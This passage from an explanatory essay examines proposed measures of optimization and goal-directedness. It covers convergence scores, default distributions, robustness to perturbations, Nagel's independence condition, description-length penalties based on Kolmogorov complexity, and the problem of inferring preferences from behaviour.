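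There is no single correct set of macrostates, either. The website Wolfram Science defines entropy as the information about a system that remains unknown after a certain set of measurements, so its value depends on which measurements someone makes. The number of macrostates also depends on the measurements, as the two sets of thermometers show.

Physics offers a principled way to weigh macrostates once someone has chosen them. Daniel C uses the stationary measure, which assigns each macrostate a size that stays the same as the system runs. In ordinary mechanics, that size is the volume of the microstates in the macrostate. In the box of gas, this measure gives the target "45 to 55" its 73% share, even though the analyst tracks only the number of particles on the left. This settles the dispute in favour of microstates, but the metal bar and the universe then score almost zero. Like Samengo,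 Daniel C applies the term optimization only to subsystems, so the analyst again has to choose a subsystem.

Daniel C nevertheless argues that entropy should not depend on the observer's beliefs. For example, the amount of free memory Maxwell's demon has determines how much more gas it can sort, whatever anyone else believes about that memory. Daniel C favours basing a state's entropy on the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of the state. This would remove the observer's probabilities from the calculation, but it still requires a coarse-graining, and a state's entropy does not show why an analyst should include that state in the target.

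### What would have happened anyway

*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* proposes another test, which is to judge a target by how probable it would be by default rather than by how many configurations it contains. On this view, moving from a large but improbable basin to a small but probable target isn't optimization, because it was likely to happen anyway. The convergence score can likewise use default probabilities in place of sizes.

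Measuring a target's size by its probability under a sensible default distribution prevents some of the tricks that make a target look small. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant considers a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either continue to hold or break in one of a million ways. If each outcome counts equally, any process that leaves the laws of physics intact scores about 20 bits. Under a sensible default distribution, it scores zero. Dummy variables also add nothing to the score if they would have been zero by default.

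Another participant gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the owner thinks the room would have had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. But if the owner had put the chance at one in a million, the robot would have scored about 20 bits for the same work.

Some people in the discussion found it odd that a measure of what the robot does should depend on what somebody believes. One of them worried that to someone who knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer, because nothing would be surprising. The participant with the robot replied that the score compares the actual world with a world without the robot, so knowing exactly what the robot will do doesn't reduce it. Anyone who objects to imagining that other world could run a controlled experiment instead, recording what happens in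 a messy room with the robot, then recreating the same mess and recording what happens without it.

This works well for a robot, although it may take a lot of rooms. If 10,000 messy rooms all stay messy, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a room becoming tidy without the robot is below about 3 in 10,000, which puts the robot's score at 11.7 bits or more. The experimenter also has to decide what else may happen in the room, since the result will change if the owner comes home and cleans up.

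One critic in the discussion argued that choosing the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". A good measure of optimization should reflect that it is easy to pick up a bottle of water within reach and very hard to make one from a uniform soup of particles. But to assign the right default probabilities, we already need to know what makes one task harder than another, which is close to what we were trying to measure. The critic expected that a correct default exists, but that it depends partly on the world and partly on the observer. Another participant thought the choice was unavoidable, and that anyone who tried to avoid it would make an equivalent one while pretending it was objective.

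Choosing a default is especially difficult for systems like Flint's, which may have no separate optimizing part to remove. Suppose we release the ball at the edge of the one-metre valley and ask how likely it would be by default to be in the middle millimetre. If the default has no gravity, the ball stays wherever someone puts it, and if all positions are equally likely, the score is 10 bits. If the default has gravity but no friction, the ball swings forever and spends about 1/1,571 of its time in the middle millimetre, so the score is 10.6 bits. If the default has both gravity and friction, the ball ends up there anyway, so the score is zero.

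Taking the default from the system itself might seem better. Most systems have a long-run distribution, which gives the share of time they eventually spend in each state. The analyst can find it by watching the system for long enough, without having to imagine removing anything.

Unfortunately, this gives every settled system a score of zero. Once a system has settled in its target, it spends no time in the rest of the basin, so the target and the basin have the same long-run probability and the score is log₂(1) = 0 bits. For example, the halving system stays at 0 after the first four steps, so the state 0 and the full set of sixteen states both have a long-run probability of 1.

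Under the long-run distribution, the systems that converge most reliably score lowest, because a system can score higher only if it keeps leaving its target. A thermostat that holds a room in the right temperature range 99% of the time scores 0.014 bits. The box of gas scores 0.46 bits because it spends 27% of its time outside "45 to 55". A counter that shows its target, 0, once every thousand steps scores 10 bits.

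### Small but arbitrary

Even if everyone agreed on a default distribution, it would determine only how much each state counts, and someone would still have to choose which states belong in the target. *Optimisation Measures* describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that illustrates this. The proposal gives a process credit for the least disturbance that would have been enough for a result at least as good. Disturbance here means relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a process makes an event with default probability p certain, the disturbance is −log₂ p.

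Suppose the tidying robot also leaves the ten books on the shelf in the same order every time, and that all 3,628,800 possible orders would be equally likely in a tidy room without the robot. The robot has then caused about 33 bits of disturbance, 11 for tidying the room and 22 for ordering the books. If the owner cares only about tidiness, the robot scores 11 bits on Garrabrant's measure. The other 22 bits were wasted, because any other order would have been just as good. But if an analyst sees the shelf afterwards and decides that this order was the goal, the robot scores all 33 bits. The analyst could also add the angle of the lamp and the folds in the curtains to the goal, and each addition would make the target smaller.

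Requiring a small target doesn't rule out arbitrary ones, because an analyst who chooses the target afterwards can make it as small as the system's behaviour allows. The requirement encourages this, since the smallest target that a system reliably reaches gets the highest score, and the analyst can find it by including only the states where the system ended up. If Flint's builders always hang the doors slightly crooked, then "a house that matches the blueprint, with slightly crooked doors" is a smaller target than "a house that matches the blueprint", so it scores higher.

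## Does recovery from perturbations rule out arbitrary targets?

Flint also requires the system to keep heading for the same target when something disturbs it. This requirement is good at excluding a target that an analyst has defined from the outcome of a single run. Suppose the deck of cards is again shuffled by a fixed sequence of cuts and riffles, and the target is the order it ended up in. Someone repeats the shuffle from the same starting order but swaps two cards halfway through. The remaining cuts and riffles rearrange the deck exactly as before, so the two cards end up in each other's places and the deck misses the target. This happens whichever of the 1,326 possible pairs is swapped.

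### Redrawing the target

The analyst can respond to each failure by adding the new ending to the target. Suppose someone runs a reversible system 1,000 times and disturbs it into a different state each time. Different states never merge, so the runs end in 1,000 different states, and a target that covers them all must have 1,000 members. The basin that these runs support also has 1,000 members, the states just after the disturbances. The score is log₂(1,000/1,000) = 0 bits, and another thousand runs would enlarge both sets equally.

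Claiming a larger basin would raise the score. If the basin were all 52! orders of the deck, a target of 1,000 orders would score about 216 bits. But the analyst would then be claiming that every order leads to one of those 1,000, and a fresh order picked at random has only a 1,000 in 8 × 10⁶⁷ chance of doing so. Redrawing therefore leaves the analyst with either a low score or a false claim, as long as each new run is judged against the target as it stood before that run.

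A *dissipative* system, which loses energy as it runs, behaves differently. If someone nudges the balls on a billiard table in 1,000 different ways, the balls will probably come to rest in 1,000 different arrangements. A target consisting of one arrangement fails the requirement, but "all balls at rest" meets it for every push that leaves the balls on the table. That target doesn't have to be redrawn, and it keeps its 213 bits if the analyst ignores the heat in the table. The requirement is somewhat useful here because it removes details of the outcome that the system doesn't reliably reproduce.

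The random map passes the same test. If someone moves it to any of its million states, it still ends up among its 1,253 or so recurrent states and keeps its 9.6 bits. It is as robust to changes of state as a system can be, but its target is gerrymandered. Requiring recovery rules out targets that are too specific, but it doesn't rule out arbitrary ones when the dynamics merge states.

### Is the requirement redundant?

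One reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argued that the perturbation clause adds nothing to the definition. The argument takes two lines:

1. By definition, the system evolves into the target from every state in its basin.
2. A perturbation that leaves the system in its basin leaves it in one of those states, so it still evolves into the target.

A perturbation that takes the system out of its basin doesn't count against it, because the definition only covers starting states inside the basin. Any system with a basin and a target therefore "recovers" from every perturbation the definition covers, however the analyst chose the target.

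One of the argument's two assumptions is that the system has enough time to converge after the last disturbance. The halving system, for example, never reaches 0 if someone resets the number to 15 after every third step, although 15 is in the basin. So a claim about recovery does add information if it specifies how often disturbances occur.

The other assumption is that the rules stay the same. Suppose the intruder with the debugger overwrites the step size in Flint's square-root program, originally 0.001, instead of the estimate. At 0.1, the estimate moves from 1.0 to 1.4 and then settles on √2 as before. At 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.125, it can't settle on √2 because each step nearby more than doubles the error. We couldn't have learned this from the original basin, which only covers what happens at a step size of 0.001.

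We can also distinguish systems by changing their rules, even when they respond alike to changes in their state. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball and valley plus a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom. Both systems recover if someone pushes the ball. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone gets stuck, but a capable robot will lift it over. Flint concludes that the system with the robot is more robust, and sees a continuous gradient between the two. The reviewer includes a similar ability in the definition of an agent, which has to steer towards an outcome in a class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in.

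However, an analyst can also redraw the target after a change to the rules, and this is easy to miss. Suppose the valley is a metre across and its height in metres is the square of the distance from the middle. The target could be described as the middle millimetre of the valley or as "the lowest point, wherever that is", and at first both descriptions refer to the same place. If someone then tilts the valley by two millimetres per metre, the lowest point moves by a millimetre, so the ball misses the target under the first description but hits it under the second.

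Relying on changes to the rules raises a further difficulty. Flint asks the analyst to study complete physical systems, and a complete description of the computer's state includes the step size, which is stored in memory. The basin then includes only the machines whose step size works, and the two-line argument applies again. The clause rules something out only if the list of perturbations is chosen independently of the basin. If the list includes every step size up to 0.2, for example, the program fails for some of them. The list should include changes to the rules, wherever the system stores them, and the target has to stay the same for every perturbation on the list.

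Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, describes a similar problem for philosophers who define a goal-directed system by what it would do in other circumstances. Such a definition is hard to state without making it circular or trivial, or leaving it open to counterexamples. "It would return to its goal after any disturbance" is false of every real system, and "it would return after any disturbance that it can recover from" is true of everything. (Tugby compares this with the trouble philosophers have had in defining dispositions, such as fragility.)

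### Estimating robustness by sampling

Once someone has chosen a range of disturbances, it is fairly easy to estimate how often a system recovers from them. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, define a measure called *basin stability*. The analyst chooses a region of states, Q, and asks what share of it leads to the state of interest. To estimate this share, the analyst picks T starting states at random from Q, runs the system from each, and counts the number M that arrive. The estimate is M/T, and if the true share is S, its standard error is

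√(S(1 − S)/T)

The standard error is largest when S is one half, so with 500 trials it is at most 0.5/√500, or about 0.022. Banerjee (2023) points out that the error depends only on the number of trials, not the number of dimensions. Menck and colleagues could therefore apply the method to networks of 100 oscillators, each with three variables, where calculating the basin's exact volume would have taken a great deal of computation.

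A simplified model of the Amazon rainforest shows why it isn't enough to test small disturbances. In the model, forest covers a share C of the land. If C is above a critical threshold, the forest grows back towards a stable level, and if it is below, the forest dies out and leaves savanna. Suppose the stable level is 0.8 and a drier climate raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of possible values of C that lead back to forest then falls from 80% to 40%. But the forest still recovers from a slight loss of trees exactly as fast as before, so a test with small disturbances would not detect this change.

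The two kinds of test can even rank systems in opposite orders. As the wiring of the oscillator networks becomes more random, the standard measure, which considers only tiny disturbances, improves, while basin stability gets worse.

The result also depends on Q. For the square-root program, the basin stability of √2 is 100% if Q runs from 0 to 15, but 50% if Q runs from −15 to 15. (Even if 500 out of 500 sampled starts succeed, up to about 0.6% of Q could still fail, at 95% confidence.) Menck and colleagues tried other regions for their oscillators and found no qualitative difference, but that finding covers only those networks.

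They also say that basin stability contains no information about the disturbances a system will actually meet, and suggest combining it with a distribution of perturbations. For example, if logging never removes more than a tenth of the land's forest cover at once, a forest with cover of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6 will recover every time, although its basin stability is only 40%.

This is a good way to supply the independent list that Flint's clause needs, but it restricts the target much less, since the analyst chooses the state of interest before sampling begins. For example, the random map's recurrent states, taken together, have a basin stability of 100%.

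### Perturbations in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes the range of disturbances an explicit part of the definition. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The analyst pastes a finite pattern p, along with a one-cell border, into a *context* c, which is an arrangement of the whole grid. The pattern is *robust* for a target P within a set of contexts C if the grid reaches P after the pattern is pasted into each context in C.

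Perturbations are therefore part of the starting state. For example, a context might contain a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, on course to hit p after fifty steps. The definition doesn't cover changes that someone makes from outside while the game is running. One commenter thought this made little difference, since we can always expand the configuration space to include the experimenter. The reply was that some outside changes probably have no equivalent inside the game.

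An analyst who fixes C first can make a falsifiable claim. But the post also defines a *minimal property*, the smallest target for which a pattern is robust within a given C. If we measure size by counting states, the minimal property is again a post-hoc target.

Most patterns fail when the contexts are demanding. A commenter who knows the game well explained that changing anything in a pattern typically makes all of it disintegrate. A block, a square of four live cells, can repair the loss of any one of them, because the remaining three each have two live neighbours and survive, while the empty corner has three and comes back to life. But a live cell placed beside the block will disrupt it. The commenter said it is an open problem whether any pattern can recover from every possible change to a single cell. *Resilient Life*, by Cika, Cohen and colleagues, tested many self-maintaining patterns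 against various perturbations and likewise found that resilience is rare.

However, any target passes when the context is undemanding. The post originally included "death" among its examples of optimizing systems. A commenter objected that there are too many ways to be dead, so the target fills much of the basin, just as high-entropy states do. A co-author replied that the intended target was a single state, the empty board, and that its basin contained every board with no group of more than three live cells. (Three is already too many, because three live cells in a row flip between a horizontal and a vertical line forever.) The commenter agreed that the empty board would then be an optimizing system.

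If the empty board qualifies, so does every finite pattern. Suppose each of twenty widely separated places far from a pattern may or may not contain a single live cell, which gives 2²⁰ contexts. Lone cells die after one step, so all of these contexts lead to the same board, and the pattern scores 20 bits even though it did nothing to remove the cells. The post was later revised because this result was considered uninteresting.

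One commenter accepted that every finite pattern counts, and compared this to a universe in which two planets are about to collide twenty light-years from Earth. The universe will reach a state in which they have collided, whatever people on Earth do. The commenter suggested treating the planets and the Earth as two independent systems, since neither can affect the other before the collision.

It therefore seems sensible to count only perturbations that interact with what we are studying. The authors took a similar view of the block, which they said would qualify if it could withstand something like a hit from a glider. A pattern would no longer get credit for recovering when the perturbation is a lone cell in a distant part of the grid. An *eater*, a pattern that absorbs incoming gliders so that only the eater remains on the board, would still get some credit, but only for gliders that arrive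 along particular paths.

### Is friction part of the system?

Every test of recovery needs a boundary between the system and whatever disturbs it. The reader who proposed new targets for the billiard balls noticed that moving this boundary can reverse the result of the test, even though the balls behave the same way.

| Target | Friction is part of the system | Friction is a perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
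| All balls in the pockets | Not an optimizing system, because the balls usually stop on the table first | An optimizing system, because undisturbed balls keep moving until they fall in |
| All balls at rest on the table | An optimizing system, because the balls always slow down and stop | Not an optimizing system, because undisturbed balls never slow down |

One objection to "all balls in the pockets" as a target is that if friction is a perturbation, the balls don't recover from it. The reader answers that Flint's definition only requires a system to tend towards its target, so a system can qualify even if perturbations always prevent it from getting there. The two-line argument also answers the objection, because a ball that has stopped in the middle of the table is outside the basin, and the definition doesn't require it to recover. An analyst can therefore defend a target that a system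 never reaches by classifying whatever stops it as a perturbation.

The same is true of the satellite. If the target is the original orbit, its thrusters are part of the system and drag is a perturbation. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the two swap roles.

Anything that acts throughout every run, as friction does, seems to belong to the system. Flint's preference for physically closed systems supports this, because sealing a billiard table in a chamber also seals in its cloth and the surrounding air. But then "all balls at rest" keeps its high score only if the analyst includes the cloth in the system while leaving its heat out of the description.

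### Nagel's independence condition

The philosopher Ernest Nagel faced much the same problem when he tried to explain what makes a system goal-directed, in a 1961 book and again in lectures in 1977. Bedau summarizes Nagel's account in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A goal-directed system is *plastic*, meaning that it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different paths. It is also *persistent*, meaning that, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from its goal. For example, the blood of mammals stays about 90% water. If an animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood.

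Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel used persistence to exclude the knee-jerk reflex from goal-directed behavior. But a pendulum that comes to rest after every gust of wind is both plastic and persistent, and so is a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the concept would be superfluous.

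Nagel therefore required the variables governing the system to be independent, so that within certain limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. A simple pendulum fails this condition because its displacement determines how strongly gravity pulls it back. Nagel did not make entirely clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau finds a problem with each reading of the condition.

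| What the condition requires | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| At least two independent variables | It admits a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
| At least two restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other |
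| Disturbing forces that are independent of the restoring forces | It excludes most goal-directed systems, because they match their response to the disturbance |
| The same, but ignoring any balance that the system itself brings about | It admits the marble in the bowl |

The last version is Nagel's reply to an earlier critic, Andrew Woodfield. Nagel illustrated it with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so keep the speed steady. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The two normally go together because of the machine's design, not because of a law of nature alone.

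Bedau answers that this is equally true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back to where it was, so its balance also depended on the structure of the system. A defender of Nagel could reply that a disconnected governor is still a working governor, whereas a shattered bowl isn't a bowl. But this doesn't help much, because someone could flatten a rubber bowl and later let it spring back into shape.

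Nagel's condition also depends on the laws of nature people know at the time, since those laws determine which variables count as independent. According to Suppes, Nagel found this acceptable. Nagel had already observed in 1961 that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that such classifications can change as physics improves.

Even if the condition worked, it would only identify which systems have goals, not what those goals are. Bedau notes that a faulty system can be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C whose sensor reads five degrees too low will hold the room at 25°C and return it to that temperature after someone opens a window. A test of recovery will therefore identify its target as 25°C instead of 20°C.

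## Does it help to name the target in advance or charge for describing it?

Tests of size and recovery both let the analyst choose the target after watching where the system goes. One direct fix is to name the target before the runs that test it. Another is to allow the analyst to name it at any time, but subtract from the score the number of bits needed to describe it.

### Testing on fresh runs

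The analyst can name a target in advance without guessing. They can watch some pilot runs, write down a target that covers where those runs ended, and then test it on new starts picked at random from the claimed basin. If 300 new runs all end in the target, the true miss rate is probably below about 1%, because a system that missed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a miss.

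A shuffled deck fails this test because reshuffling it will almost never produce an order already on the list.

The random map usually passes, however. Each run ends up in a cycle, and the analyst can list every state on that cycle. In a large random map, a few cycles attract most of the starting states. After n runs, the chance that the next one enters a new cycle is close to 1/(2n + 1). After 1,000 pilot runs, there is therefore about an 88% chance that the next 300 runs all enter cycles already on the list. Fresh runs expose a target that fitted the pilot runs by luck, but the random map's rule does lead to its target.

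The test also needs a system that someone can run again. Nobody can restart life on Earth 300 times to see whether it reaches the same forms.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

Even a target that perfectly predicts a system's behaviour may reveal nothing about a goal. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant describes a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in one of three holes. It lands in the large hole twice as often as the medium one and ten times as often as the small one. The participant suggests that something like a utility function could express these frequencies, but concedes that it "gets a bit circular" to define a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then measure the system's optimization against it.

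Ranking the holes by how often the ball lands in them is circular, because that ranking always gives the highest possible average score. If each hole counts equally by default, a ball scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in the best hole, 0.58 bits in the second best, and zero in the worst. The average under this ranking is 1.17 bits. If the small hole had caught the most balls and the large hole the fewest, we would have reversed the ranking and found 1.17 bits again. A ranking chosen without seeing where the balls landed could have given as little as 0.28 bits.

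Scoring on fresh runs removes only part of the circularity. If we rank the holes using the first hundred balls and score the next hundred, a lucky streak in the first batch won't inflate the result. But the large hole still ranks first only because balls fall into it.

### Altair's answer

Alex Altair studies optimization as movement up an ordering of states. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* addresses the problem of orderings chosen after the fact. Altair thinks probability theory has already solved a nearly identical puzzle. The puzzle is why twenty heads in a row make us suspect the coin, even though a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other sequence of twenty flips.

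We compare the fair coin with other explanations. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and nearly all the rest are fair. A fair coin gives twenty heads in a row once in 1,048,576 tries on average, while the other coin does so every time. After twenty heads, the odds are about 105 to 1 that we have the coin that always lands heads.

Now suppose the flips give a jumbled sequence. A coin that always produces that sequence would explain the result perfectly, but there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and we had no reason to expect this one more than the others. If one coin in 10,000 always produces some fixed sequence, and every sequence is equally likely to be the fixed one, the odds against having a fixed-sequence coin are still 10,000 to 1 after the flips, because the low prior probability that this sequence was the fixed one exactly cancels the perfect fit.

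Altair applies the same reasoning to optimization, comparing the hypothesis that a system reached its final state by chance with the hypothesis that it contains a mechanism that steered it there. A mechanism for reaching a special-looking state is plausible enough to become the more likely explanation, but a mechanism for reaching one particular jumbled state starts out with almost no probability.

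Altair identifies special states using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The hypotheses are all possible programs, and shorter programs get more weight. This picks up patterns that people would miss, such as flips that match the binary digits of pi. Altair also gives a reason to expect real targets to be simple. If an optimizing process stores its ordering inside itself, the ordering has to be much smaller than a full state of the system, because the process is only part of the system. That seems right for a robot with a list of instructions, but a ball in a valley doesn't store an ordering.

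One difficulty is that a process can aim at a state with no pattern in it. Suppose a safe has a random seven-digit combination, and a burglar dials it at the first attempt. The digits look like any others, but the burglar was clearly aiming for them. They can be described briefly as "the combination that opens this safe", but that description refers to the safe as well as the digits. *Conditional complexity* allows for this. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) defines it as the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another as input. The combination has low conditional complexity when the input describes the lock's mechanism.

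In a sequel, *draft inferring minimizers*, Altair asks how to apply Kolmogorov complexity to a system's whole trajectory. Altair distinguishes orderings that have a lowest element from those that don't. For example, ordering the integers by absolute value makes 0 the lowest, but the usual ordering has no lowest integer. The draft is unfinished and doesn't answer the question.

### Charging for the description

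We can turn the same idea into a penalty with an exact guarantee. Before seeing any outcome, the analyst fixes a code that gives each target a codeword made of 0s and 1s. The code must be a *prefix code*, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 make a prefix code, but 0 and 01 can't both belong to one. The *description length* of a target T, written L(T), is the number of digits in its codeword. If P(T) is the target's default probability, then:

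net score = −log₂ P(T) − L(T)

When the default distribution makes every state in the basin equally likely, the first term is the convergence score.

In a prefix code, the sum of 2^(−L(T)) over all targets is at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the chance that the sequence begins with a given codeword of length L is 2^(−L). The sequence can't begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which a prefix code doesn't allow. The probabilities for all the codewords therefore add up to at most 1.

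Now suppose that nothing is optimizing, so the outcome comes from the default distribution. The analyst looks at the outcome, searches the entire code, and picks whichever target containing it has the highest net score. The chance of reaching m bits or more is still at most 2^(−m), for the following reasons:

1. A target has a net score of at least m exactly when P(T) is at most 2^(−m) × 2^(−L(T)).
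2. The analyst can claim m bits only if the outcome falls in at least one such target. The chance of this is no more than the sum of those targets' default probabilities.
3. By the first step, that sum is at most 2^(−m) times the sum of 2^(−L(T)), which Kraft's inequality limits to 1.

Chance produces a net score of 10 bits at most once in 1,024 tries, however late the analyst chooses the target. If a code has 1,024 targets, each with a 10-bit codeword, searching through all of them gives the analyst 1,024 opportunities for a fluke. Subtracting the 10 bits for the codeword from the score cancels this advantage.

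The table applies the charge to 100 flips of a coin that is fair by default. The charges are assumed, except the one for the copied sequence, which is 101 digits: one to mark it as a literal copy and one for each flip.

| Target | Bits before the charge | Charge | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| The first 100 binary digits of pi | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| At least 75 heads | 21.8 | 16 | 5.8 |
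| At least 60 heads | 5.1 | 16 | −10.9 |
| The exact sequence, copied down afterwards | 100 | 101 | −1 |

Suppose the coin then produces the copied sequence a second time. The default probability that both rounds match it is 2^(−200), but the analyst describes the target only once, so the net score is 200 − 101 = 99 bits. The 100 bits from the first round roughly offset the description length, and the second round tests a target that was, in effect, named in advance. Naming the target in advance and charging for its description are therefore two ways to correct the same problem.

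For the random map, listing the 1,253 recurrent states takes about 13,900 bits, and one run gains only 9.6. But the states only need to be listed once, and every further run gains another 9.6 bits. After about 1,440 runs, the net score is above zero and still rising. By then we can be sure that the runs aren't ending at random places, but the target is just as arbitrary as before.

The charge is also closely related to Altair's comparison of hypotheses. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the standard result that any probability distribution w has a matching prefix code, in which the codeword for x is at most −log₂ w(x) + 1 digits long. Choosing a code therefore amounts to deciding how plausible each target is before seeing the outcome. A 10-bit charge for "all heads" corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−10) for a coin that always lands heads. After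 100 heads, the odds in favour of that coin over a fair one are 2^(−10) to 2^(−100), or 2⁹⁰ to 1, and the exponent, 90, is the net score.

### Arbitrary targets with short descriptions

Many systems without a purpose pass this test easily because their targets are simple. For the sixteen billiard balls, the target "all balls at rest" gains 213 bits. Its description in plain text takes 144 bits, at eight bits per character including an end marker, which leaves 69 bits after a single run. For the ball in the valley, the middle millimetre gains only about 10 bits per run. A 40-character description takes 320 bits, so the total gain exceeds the description length after 33 runs.

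Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that the extreme values of an optimization problem are, under certain circumstances, more likely to have low complexity. If so, a physical system that settles wherever its energy is lowest will often settle in a state with a short description. They also argue that different problems are more likely to share an extreme point than if extremes were purely random. So two systems may end up in the same simple state without sharing a purpose.

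The description "the states this rule leads to" also works for any rule, and it is short whenever the rule is short. One example is the rule "square the number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2¹¹²¹³ − 1". Rules of this kind seem to behave much like random maps, and John Pollard's method for factoring large numbers relies on that. If this one does too, its recurrent states gain about 5,606 bits. We can describe them in about a hundred characters, or 800 bits, which leaves a net gain of about 4,800 bits, even though the states would look like a jumble.

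The million-state random map doesn't have this shortcut if its description has to stand alone. A description such as "the states this rule leads to" would have to include the rule itself, and listing a successor for each of a million states takes about 20 million bits.

But the burglar's case showed that a description sometimes has to refer to the system. If such references aren't penalized, "the combination that opens this safe" gets a low penalty, and so does "the states this system keeps returning to", which gets the same penalty for every system, including the random map. Allowing these references therefore lets in every post-hoc target with a low penalty, but forbidding them means failing to count the burglar as an optimizer.

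### Which language?

The charge also depends on the language of the descriptions. Ray Solomonoff showed how to limit this dependence by using a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given a fixed string of translation instructions followed by the other machine's program. Switching to a universal machine therefore lengthens any description by at most the length of those instructions.

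The instructions may be long, though. Bauwens and colleagues report that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to "differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". That was precise enough for his example, the complexity of *War and Peace*, but a hundred bits is more than the net score of "all heads" or "all balls at rest", so two analysts using different reasonable languages could disagree about whether either target scores anything.

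An unreasonable language can do much worse. If we put a 1 in front of every codeword in any prefix code, we can use the codeword 0 for one jumbled sequence of 100 flips and still have a prefix code. Describing that sequence then takes 1 bit, so its net score is 99 bits, and every other description is only one bit longer than before.

The guarantee against chance holds even here, provided that the analyst fixes the language before seeing the outcome. A fair coin will almost never produce the one sequence to which the language gives a short description. But an analyst who chooses the language afterwards can pick one that gives a short description to whatever happened. The charge therefore lets the analyst choose the target after seeing the outcome only if the language was fixed beforehand.

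If we require a description language to be universal instead of just optimal, we don't rule out any more ways of assigning complexity to strings. Kolmogorov asked only that a language be *optimal*, meaning that its descriptions are never longer than another language's by more than a constant. Solomonoff's universality is a stronger requirement, but Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal language there is a universal one that gives every string exactly the same complexity.

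Another problem is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who finds a short description of a target can still show it, but it is hard to prove that a target has none and is therefore gerrymandered. According to Bauwens and colleagues, any computable lower bound on complexity stays below some fixed number, however complex the strings are. Beyond that number, no fixed procedure can prove that a target that looks jumbled lacks a short description. A list of the states favoured by the squaring rule would look as arbitrary as the random map's.

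### Can simplicity identify a goal?

A high net score shows only that chance under the default distribution is a poor explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to then identify a goal, even if we know exactly how someone would act in every situation.

They divide behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each state, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Many pairs fit any policy. For someone who plays chess quite well but makes mistakes, they include the following:

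- The player wants to win and plans imperfectly, which is what most people would say.
- The player wants nothing, and the planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- The player wants to make exactly these moves and chooses perfectly. The reward is 1 for each move the player makes and 0 for every other move.
- The player wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always does the worst thing by that standard.
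- The player wants to lose, and has a planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it receives.

The third pair uses the same kind of function that Kloumann and Tygert set aside. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair favours the wrong ones. A short program can recover the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Short programs can also build the second, third and fourth pairs from the policy, so those three are within a small constant of the simplest possible pair. The fifth differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it has nearly the same complexity.

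Their proof assumes a language in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a reward, have short programs. They acknowledge that the result fails in some contrived languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the policy, but this is a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the pair would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also judge the same behaviour differently. In simpler terms, *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour. To find the preferences, we have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann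 call normative assumptions, which we can't get from observation alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the sensible pair could be the simplest way to generate the policy. The three degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so if the policy's shortest description is "a person with these biases pursuing these goals", a search that starts with the simplest descriptions will find the sensible pair first. In his view, the arguments about bias show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. He didn't say he believed the sensible pair is the simplest, only that the paper hadn't ruled this out.

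Kokotajlo also compared the problem with physics, where we explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. We could reverse part of any theory and cancel the reversal elsewhere in it. If simplicity failed as a guide to preferences for that reason, he argued, it would fail everywhere.

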